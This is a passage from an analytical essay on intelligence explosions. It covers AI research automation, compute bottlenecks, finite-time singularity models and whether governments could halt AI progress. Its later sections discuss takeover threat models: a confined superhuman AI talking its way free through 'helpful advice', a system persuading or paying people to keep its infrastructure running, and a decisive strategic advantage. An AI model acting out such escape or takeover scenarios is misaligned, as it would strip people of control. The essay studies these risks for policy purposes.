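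The estimate is too cautious because, for simplicity, Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's pace, even though they expect automation to give a company the equivalent of millions of researchers. If even a small part of that workforce were useful straight away, the pace would jump at the start.

But the equation may not apply to such a workforce. Economists developed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it has no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. As Ho and Whitfill observe, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

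### Does research run out of compute?

Millions of AI researchers might have plenty of ideas and too few chips to test them on. Whether that would stop an explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if only large, expensive experiments can show whether an idea works, more thinking soon stops helping.

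Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, so a shortage of one needn't hold back progress for long. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. At zero, extra researchers without extra compute add nothing.

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at whether the companies bought much more compute per employee when compute became cheaper relative to wages, which would suggest that the companies could use compute in place of people.

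In the basic model, research needs labour and compute, and the estimate of *σ* is 2.58. Labour and compute are therefore strong substitutes, and a software-driven explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. In the other model, research needs labour and experiments close in size to the largest current models, and the estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments are close to perfect complements.

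The two models give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of an experiment. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest AI models need ten times as much of it, and a company buys ten times as much compute. In the basic model, the company bought more because compute became cheaper. In the other model, each experiment costs five times as much as before, and the company runs the same number. It paid the higher price rather than use extra staff in place of experiments, which suggests that staff can't replace them.

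The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year: experiments took about 90% of research and development compute, and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

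The basic estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks give qualitatively similar results, but when they calculate the prices another way, *σ* in the basic model falls to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements.

Better software might also ease a shortage of compute, since a company that doubles its software efficiency can run twice as many experiments of a given size. This is a good objection to the basic model, but it fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The same efficiency gain lets developers train larger models, so the number of full-sized experiments stays the same.

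In a case between these extremes, compute always matters but never blocks progress completely. Ho and Whitfill estimate that *r* should then be a third as large, which brings all their central estimates below 1. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up therefore depends on leaving compute out.

A compute bottleneck could still allow an explosion by their definition. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a case in which labour and compute are mild complements (*σ* of about 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, so that a year of progress takes 12 days. The acceleration would stop at that limit, but only after the world had changed enormously.

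### If people still do some of the research

The estimates above assume that AI does all the research. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if AI's *capability* and *efficiency* both improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work it gets out of each chip on those tasks.

Efficiency and capability both have to exceed a threshold of 1, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the rest still depend on people. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks.

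Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives capability a score of 3.45, well above the threshold, compared with the 1.07 for efficiency in the table.

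When he varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure mainly shows how little the data can rule out. His firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases, so hard-to-automate tasks may matter less than people assume. But his model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't account for a shortage of compute for experiments or training.

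### Self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues reserve the word "explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs, and ask whether it could happen. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion. It isn't sufficient, since progress could speed up very slowly.

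Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if these three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency

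The first is about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the third at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. At that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the score.

The remaining unknown is how much research effort increases with capability. There is almost no evidence on this, so they work out what the increase would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Suppose efficiency triples in a year while AI gains seven points. Research effort must also triple to produce the next tripling on schedule, which takes seven successive rises of slightly more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would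 meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

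Both figures are uncertain, and fairly small changes to them reverse the comparison. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and mean that progress had already passed it. Another of their estimates, 2.5-fold a year, would raise the threshold to about 18%.

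The 9% per point is based on a survey in which people estimated that their own productivity had risen fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point. The survey behind the 9% also appeared with the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it asked about people's work, which is only one part of what research needs.

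The gain per point could also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the first eight points contributed nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point was worth about 19%, which is above the 15% threshold. The gap between the 9% average and the threshold is therefore not a reliable safety margin.

Even a real acceleration could be short or narrow. AI might get much better at one part of building models until the parts it can't improve limit further progress, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. In a METR test, AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than human progress did. AI could also become very good at optimising algorithms without improving much at other work, so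 a company might record an explosion in its own measurements while the rest of the economy changed little.

### Exponential growth is a much weaker test

Some people count any exponential growth in AI as an intelligence explosion. By that definition, the explosion began years ago and it is too late to halt AI before it, because AI progress is already exponential. METR's time horizon, for example, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Exponential growth would be remarkable if the supply of people and chips were fixed, because the three elasticities would have to multiply to exactly 1. It is less remarkable now because both supplies are growing quickly.

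An even weaker definition would count any technology that helps improve itself. Cunningham and colleagues remark that this could apply to almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Chan and colleagues rule out both definitions by requiring a break from the fast but fairly steady progress of recent years.

### Drawing a line and acting on it

Progress can speed up by any amount, so someone has to choose how fast it must be to count as an explosion. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach twice today's pace about nine and a half months after full automation, three times after nearly 13 months, and ten times after 17. A government that set its threshold at twice today's pace would have seven or eight months before progress reached ten times today's pace, and one that set it at three times would have about four and a half. Either government would spend part of that time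 measuring progress, and would have to compare it with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe. They acknowledge that the onset is hard to identify, and propose that companies report indicators such as the share of research that AI does.

A halt would have to stop AI systems from doing AI research, or at least stop companies from using the results to build better systems. A freeze on new chips would break the loop that runs through revenue but not the software loop, and companies could move existing chips from other uses to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

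Whether a chip freeze would work therefore depends on which side is right in the dispute about compute. If experiments must grow with the largest models, a freeze might stall the software loop too. Another reason to think it could, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that many recent algorithms work best in very large training runs. But developers may have found those algorithms because they had ever more chips to use them on. If they stopped getting more chips, they or their AI systems might look for methods that get more out of small runs.

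This kind of explosion takes time, unlike the arrival of a superhuman machine, so people can in principle act while it is happening. A slowdown could be enough to prevent it. If governments held progress to twice today's pace, there would be no explosion by this definition, even if AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues propose something similar, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Superhuman machines could still arrive under such a limit, only later, because it would not keep AI below any particular level.

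## Unlimited growth in finite time as the defining event

Cunningham and colleagues use the strictest definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. On a graph, the capability curve gets steeper and steeper as it approaches a vertical line at a particular date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and they call the vertical line an asymptote.

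Almost nobody expects AI capabilities to become infinite, but the asymptote comes from the same equations that Chan et al. and others use to estimate how quickly AI research could speed up. Anyone who relies on those estimates needs to know how the equations behave near the asymptote and where they stop applying.

### The equation behind the asymptote

Most of these models come down to one equation:

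d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

The rate of change of *A*, some measure of AI capability, equals *k* times *A* to the power *p*. The constant *k* scales the growth rate, and the growth exponent *p* measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

- If *p* is below 1, each doubling of *A* takes longer than the one before. At *p* = 0, for example, *A* rises along a straight line.
- If *p* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.
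- If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and *A* reaches infinity at a definite date.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows how the equation follows from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues' equation for software quality comes from the same model. With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* can't even grow exponentially. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour grows in proportion to *A*, and the model becomes:

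d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

As before, *λ* measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and *β*, the fishing-out parameter, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The constant *k* is proportional to the amount of compute raised to the power *λ*. The growth exponent *p* is 1 + *λ* − *β*, and because *r* is *λ*/*β*, *p* = 1 + *β*(*r* − 1). So *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is, but the two can differ a lot. If *r* is 2, *p* is 1.5 when *β* is 0.5 and 3 when *β* is 2. It is easy to confuse *p* with *r* because Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent.

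Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, apply the equation to Chan and colleagues' central estimates, as an illustration rather than a forecast. This gives an exponent *p* of 1.39. The tenfold speed-up still comes after about 17 months, and the equation reaches infinity at 19 months. The date depends heavily on how far *p* is above 1. With Tadepalli's *r* of 1.07 and a *λ* of 1, reaching infinity takes more than eight years.

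### What a late slowdown buys

An invented example shows how the time runs out. Let *p* be 1.5, let *k* be 1 per year, and let *A* start at 1. The time left before the asymptote, in years, is then 2 divided by the square root of *A*. Suppose that a government halves *k*, perhaps by halving the compute that companies may use for AI research. (That would halve *k* if *λ* is 1.)

| *A* when the slowdown starts | Time left without it | Time left with it | Time gained |
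|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 7.6 months | 15.2 months | 7.6 months |
| 100 | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |

*A* takes more than 16 months to rise from 1 to 10, but only about five more to rise from 10 to 100. A government that spends those five months deciding loses over two-thirds of what the slowdown would have gained.

Halving the pace of any process doubles the time left, so slowing down early would also help under exponential growth. The difference is in how much time is left at a given level of capability. Suppose that the danger begins at *A* = 10,000. In the example, *A* reaches that level after almost two years, and passes 100 only about two months before that. An exponential curve that reached 10,000 on the same date would pass 100 at the halfway point, with about a year left.

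By contrast, a complete six-month pause delays the singularity by six months whenever it starts, provided that companies don't use the time to stockpile chips and ideas. At *A* = 100, that is more than twice the delay from the slowdown.

Halving *k* postpones the asymptote but doesn't remove it. Li and colleagues find that the same happens if companies divert a constant share of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety. The asymptote disappears only if the diverted share grows fast enough as capability rises. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, diverting 47% of the AI workforce at ten times today's capability, and 85% at a thousand times, would leave ordinary exponential growth.

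### Infinity as a sign that the model has failed

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The curve had an asymptote at Friday, 13 November 2026, when population would reach infinity. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), its forecasts were closer than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s. Around 1993 the real population began to fall behind the curve, partly because birth rates had dropped. The curve had fit 2,000 years of data and predicted well for three decades, but that did not mean population would keep following it to infinity.

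Ord isn't sure whether anyone who works on intelligence explosions believes that *A* will actually reach infinity. Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues treat infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down. AI might reach the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or lack training data on some subjects. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it still couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.

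The equation can still be useful. Exponential growth never lasts either, but it describes the early spread of a disease well. Ord argues that a curve with an asymptote might fit for only a short time but cover a very large range of capabilities. In the invented example, *A* reaches 10,000 about a week before the asymptote. If growth followed the curve that far and then stopped, someone who had planned for infinite growth would be wrong about the date by only a week. Real growth would probably slow down well before its ceiling, so the error would be larger. The asymptote is best read as the date by which something the model leaves out must have made growth depart from the curve.

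### Accelerating growth that never reaches infinity

Under the equation with *A*^*p*, all growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces *kA*^*p* with *f*(*A*), which can be any rule that gives the rate of growth at each level of capability. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), and adding up all the gains from today's level, *A*₀, gives the time to infinity:

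*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, there is an asymptote. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. (*f*(*A*) must also stay above zero, or growth would stop on the way.)

The rule *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* doesn't meet the condition. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, so *A* grows faster than any exponential, but it is still finite on every date. If *A* starts at 10 and time runs in years, *A* is about 520 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

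Growth might follow this rule if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as the others make discoveries. Ord reports that Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, preferred this rule in 2003 because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil therefore doubted that there would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord considers this kind of growth a narrow possibility, since even slightly diminishing returns could prevent it.

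The rule also shows why Cunningham and colleagues need two separate terms. They call acceleration self-sustaining if a 1% rise in *A* increases the rate of improvement by more than 1%. Under *A* log *A*, the increase is about 1.4% when *A* is 10 and 1.07% when *A* is a million. It always stays above 1%, so the acceleration is self-sustaining, but it never becomes an explosion by their definition.

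### Why generation time matters

Ord's main argument concerns generation time, the time one AI generation takes to produce the next. The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped produce another. In practice, a company has to train a new model before that model can do research.

Suppose each generation takes six months and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, *A* grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. Only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* never reaches infinity. If the same growth were continuous, *A* would reach infinity after six months.

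A fixed generation time therefore rules out an asymptote, however much each generation gains. So does any lower limit on generation time.

An asymptote requires generation times to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord takes an early example from Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the work that makes computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of these systems, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would take four years in total.

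The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the gains in speed needn't be exponential. If the tenth generation of machines is 10 times as fast as the first, the hundredth 100 times as fast, and so on, the generation times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite. If the tenth is 100 times as fast and the hundredth 10,000 times, the total is finite. Both models leave out the growing amounts of labour and money that faster chips have required.

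Ord generalises this in what he calls the Singularity Theorem. *A* reaches infinity in finite time if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in *A* add up to infinity.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If each generation takes half as long as the last, *A* reaches infinity in finite time even if each generation adds only 1. But if the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* years, *A* is still finite after any finite time, even if each generation multiplies it by 2^*A*.

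Doubling time, a more familiar measure, doesn't show the difference. In the example where each generation adds *A*², the doubling time falls from six months to about 17 days by the fifth generation, although every generation still takes six months.

Li and colleagues reach the same result with a continuous equation in which an advance speeds up research only after a fixed delay. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central estimates, *A* no longer grows without limit in finite time. But the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so *A* could go from a thousand to a million in one period and from a million to a trillion in the next. Li and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a system with both instant and delayed feedback.

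### How likely an asymptote is

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. AI can take only seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change.

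He describes a course that he finds plausible, in which each generation improves *A* by the same percentage:

1. *A* grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens the generations, so growth accelerates.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster pace.
4. *A* approaches a ceiling and levels off.

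An equation with *p* above 1 could fit the second stage well and then fail in the third. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, and that an asymptote is less likely than the economic models suggest. He doesn't give a probability for either outcome.

His theorem is sound mathematics, and it is hard to see how a company could train or test anything in zero time. How reassuring this is depends on how short the shortest generation is. If Solomonoff's generations stopped shrinking at one week, they would reach that length after nearly four years. Computer speed would then double every week, which people trying to keep control would hardly be able to distinguish from an asymptote.

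Ord doesn't present the result as reassuring. If AI research ran ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, even though the growth curve would keep the same shape.

### What would become infinite

In the models based on Jones's equation, *A* measures efficiency rather than intelligence. If *A* went to infinity, a fixed stock of chips could run an unlimited number of researchers, each no better than the AI that first took over the work. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion. He treats it as a rough lower limit on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he points out that these models do not include the intelligence explosion itself.

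Unlimited efficiency might not make AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics. Ord thinks performance may level off on problems without such a check, however much computing power AI has.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. A system that gets 100% right never fails, so its average number of tasks between failures is infinite. METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. Ord notes that an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, and that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Anyone who defines the explosion as infinite capability therefore has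 to specify which capability they mean.

This definition is less sensitive to the choice of scale than definitions based on speed. Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale. Chess programs improve roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, Elo, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, so the asymptote appears on either scale.

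### What this means for a halt

If the explosion is strictly defined as unlimited growth in finite time, it will never happen, because no real AI system will become infinitely capable. Any halt would then come "before the explosion", even one that people attempted after they had lost all control. Ord doesn't say this, but it follows from the strict definition and the reasons to expect a limit. A politician who used that definition to say that there is still time to act before the explosion would be right no matter when they said it, so the claim would be uninformative.

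The definition is more useful as a warning about shrinking intervals between generations. The onset would then be the point at which those intervals start to shorten in a way that could continue. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm that an asymptote lies ahead, because its existence depends on how growth behaves at every level of capability up to infinity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, *A* would stay finite on every date, although many people would see a curve on its way to infinity. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, to show at least whether the intervals are shrinking.

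To prevent an asymptote, a halt or slowdown would have to stop generation times from falling towards zero. Ord lists speed limits and enforced pauses among the possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, but he doesn't propose a minimum generation time, though his theorem suggests one. If governments required at least six months between generations, and companies couldn't get round the rule by improving scaffolds in the meantime, there could be no asymptote. This wouldn't be enough to make progress safe, so the rule would also need to limit how much each generation may gain. In the example where each generation adds *A*², the generations take exactly six months, and *A* still rises more than three-millionfold in two and a half years.

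A response has to start early, as the invented example of a late slowdown suggests. Li and colleagues calculate how early, using a version of the model in which improvements arrive at random times and each one doubles *A*. If a response takes 12 months and must be in place before the asymptote with 95% probability, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. This calculation assumes that people know the model's parameters exactly, which nobody does. Chan and colleagues' calculation begins when AI takes over all the research, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already below that threshold. By that standard, a government that needs a year to respond would have to start before AI research is fully automated.

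## Irresistibility as the defining event

Some writers define the event by the loss of human control. Vinge wrote that, from the human point of view, the singularity would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Wikipedia's article on the singularity has long defined it as the point at which technological growth becomes uncontrollable and irreversible. *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, describes a process that ends with an AI "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". On definitions like these, the event is the onset of irresistibility, when no feasible group of people could any longer stop the process or oppose what it produces.

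Few people define the singularity as the point when a halt stops being possible. According to AISafety.info, the various definitions have stressed the rate of acceleration, self-improvement loops and unknowability. But someone who wants a halt would want to know when that point comes.

"Irreversible" is a much weaker term than "uncontrollable". The invention of the atomic bomb is irreversible because nobody can make physicists forget how to build one, yet governments still decide how many to build. Kurzweil's definition, in which technology irreversibly transforms human life, could likewise come true while people remained in charge throughout. A halt requires only that people can still stop development, not that they can reverse what has already happened.

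The claim that AI "can't be stopped" might mean that no one can resist the race to build it, that no one can stop an intelligence explosion once it has begun, or that no one can oppose the resulting system or its owner. People often switch between these claims without noticing, although the evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

### Can anyone stop the race?

Vinge thought a ban would only let someone else get there first, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was terrified of it. The advantages he saw in getting there first were economic, military and even artistic.

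Vinge applied the same reasoning to rules built into a superhuman machine, like the laws that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous design. If he is right, a slowdown that relies on such rules would fail for the same reason as a ban.

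This is a strong argument against stopping alone. If one of five leading companies stops, the other four carry on and probably hire its staff. The argument is weaker against an agreement among all the major governments, because "someone else" would then have to be a government that cheats or a group that hides from all of them. How easily either could do so depends on how much equipment it needs.

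Vinge also assumes that the winner of the race gains something. A government that expected a machine to escape its control would have little reason to build it first. Vinge's best reply would be that nobody builds such a machine in one step. Every earlier advance is useful, and the last one may look just like the others. I find this a convincing explanation of how frightened people could keep racing. It also gives them a reason to limit development early, and it doesn't show that every such limit would fail.

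Bans have sometimes done more than change who gets a technology first. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, although the military advantage is enormous and many more countries could build them. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. But people and governments have also broken bans and norms. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. A Chinese scientist broke a widely shared norm by editing the genes of twin girls, which he announced in 2018, and a court later jailed him.

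These examples show that Vinge was wrong to treat bans as useless in general, but they don show that a ban on AI would work. Cloning people offers hardly any competitive advantage, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. Restraint on nuclear weapons began only after the first country had built and used them, and it has survived a few cheats. A halt on AI could not survive even one if a single superintelligence would be enough for a catastrophe.

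His argument is also about whether somebody builds superhuman machines, and doesn't address how long a ban could delay them. Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011) starts from a view of the long run close to Vinge's. Dai, a computer engineer, assumes that people will sooner or later want to build a "Friendly" superintelligence, one that acts on human values, since otherwise an unfriendly one will probably arise or civilisation will collapse. But he thinks people of current intelligence are unlikely to build a Friendly one and run a high risk of building an unfriendly one by accident. He therefore suggests investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce more geniuses, and trying to delay "all significant AI efforts" until those geniuses have grown up. Such a halt would probably have to last at least 25 years.

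In the comments, one reader predicted the objection that once people are intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, economic, political and psychological forces will drive somebody to do it within a few decades, and the new geniuses probably won't be ready in time. The reply was that an attempt to build a Friendly one first probably wouldn't be fast enough either. It would also spur competitors on, its ideas and code would leak, and its staff might build the wrong thing by mistake. They would also find it hard to campaign against AI while building it. Both sides could accept that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, but they disagree about whether people can delay it long enough to make a difference.

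Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) criticises a plan the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had around 2013 to build a world-altering Friendly AI. He argues that people could have known then that it was a bad plan, partly because a small team could easily miss hidden problems. He still favours trying to pause or slow AI development. One commenter, who described the comment as about a quarter devil's advocacy, replied that superintelligence takes ideas rather than much compute and that "ultimately someone is going to build it". The commenter argued that if an international project paused to wait for global consensus, somebody else would build it in the meantime, but still thought people can and should try to delay it.

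Another commenter thought that nobody should build artificial general intelligence, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, given a way to make it safe. Dai wouldn't endorse this, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. This reasoning can also make a race harder to stop, because if three groups all follow it, each will take the others' projects as proof that someone is going to build it anyway.

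Such beliefs can change. In 2023 the institute whose plan Dai attacked made it one of its main aims to secure an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

A single act wouldn't be enough to end the race, though, because a halt has to last. Some people have imagined using a safe and limited AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use for AI. Dai objects that everyone would start building new ones the next day.

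### Can anyone stop the process once it has begun?

If the race sets off an intelligence explosion, people's chance of stopping it depends largely on whether they can act faster than it grows. Vinge expected it to be faster than any previous technical revolution, and imagined that we might be in the "Post-Human era" within a month or two, or even a day or two. *AI Takeoff* also describes a "soft takeoff", in which an AI improves itself over years or decades, perhaps because its learning algorithm is too demanding for the hardware. That would leave time for several attempts to stop it.

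But even a fast process can be stopped if people decide how to respond before it begins. An electrical surge is too fast for anyone to react to, and a circuit breaker installed beforehand still stops it. Governments could similarly agree in advance that data centres must shut down when some measurement passes a limit.

Vinge doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one day for the masters is more than 2,700 years for the prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring freedom. The argument is persuasive if the machine's builders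 keep asking for its advice and acting on it, which they probably would, since they built it for that purpose. It doesn't show that they couldn't switch the machine off soon after turning it on.

An early reply to Vinge argues, in terms borrowed from physics, that any singularity becomes non-singular once you add a simple "resistive term", and that the real world always has one because nothing works perfectly. Power fails, parts break and supplies run out.

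As mathematics, this is correct. Take a quantity *A* that starts at 1 and grows according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*², with time in years. It reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now add a small resistance that grows faster than *A* does:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*² − 0.001*A*³

The two terms on the right cancel when *A* is 1,000, so *A* never goes above that. But *A* still reaches 900 about three days after the original curve would have gone to infinity. For anyone living through it, a 900-fold rise in about a year would be hard to tell from an infinite one. Ord's minimum generation time similarly rules out an asymptote without making growth slow. Resistance in this sense guarantees a limit, but people may lose control well before growth reaches it.

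The reply also argues that anyone or anything that races ahead of humanity still needs electricity, materials and protection, and has to deal with everyone else to get them. Today's AI systems couldn't run for long without people to operate power stations, repair data centres and make chips. This gives people a means of stopping the process for as long as those jobs need them. They could lose it if robots took over the jobs, or if a system persuaded or paid enough people to keep doing them.

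### Can anyone oppose the result?

An intelligence explosion might slow down or stop by itself and still produce a system that nobody can successfully oppose. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. The holder of this advantage might be the AI itself, or a company or government that controls it.

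If a company controls the system, the rest of the world may be unable to stop the system while a dozen executives could still switch it off. A halt would then be technically easy but would depend entirely on those executives' consent.

Bostrom argues that the chance of one project getting such an advantage depends on how fast the takeoff is. If it lasts only days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. For example, a rival following exactly the same path three months behind the leader would not have started its takeoff by the time the leader finished. If the takeoff lasts for decades, others have time to catch up.

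| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over the rival |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

The rival is three months behind in every row, so the leader's advantage depends on how much it improves in that time. But if the rival can copy each advance within two weeks, the leader's advantage in the last row shrinks to a factor of four. So the risk that one project overtakes the world depends on both how fast it improves and how well it keeps its secrets.

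Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected as a book. In November 2008 Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make still better tools, and then burst out and dominate most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement do happen, but they usually run out quickly, and very few have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

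Hanson compared UberTool with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped his team would use better computer tools to build even better ones. The tools eventually spread widely, but the team didn't take over anything. He expects AI to develop in a similar way, through many small innovations scattered across many firms that buy, sell and copy one another's work. He thinks a firm that cut itself off to protect its secrets would lose more than it gained.

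Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools weren't recursive enough, because they helped with a small part of the work and left the brains doing the rest unchanged. He argued that an AI that improves its own thinking also improves its ability to make the next improvement. He also cited human evolution, in which fairly modest differences between human and chimpanzee brains gave humans control over chimpanzees' future, and chimpanzees had no way to trade for a share of the advantage.

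I think AI development so far looks more like Hanson's picture. Several large companies have stayed fairly close together, and ideas have moved between them through papers, products and staff. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people have done most of the research so far, and Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens when they no longer do. A company that automated its research could stop publishing and hire nobody who might later leave, which would close off two of the ways rivals catch up.

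Some people hold a view in between. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik expects a soft takeoff across society but doesn't rule out a single project suddenly pulling ahead.

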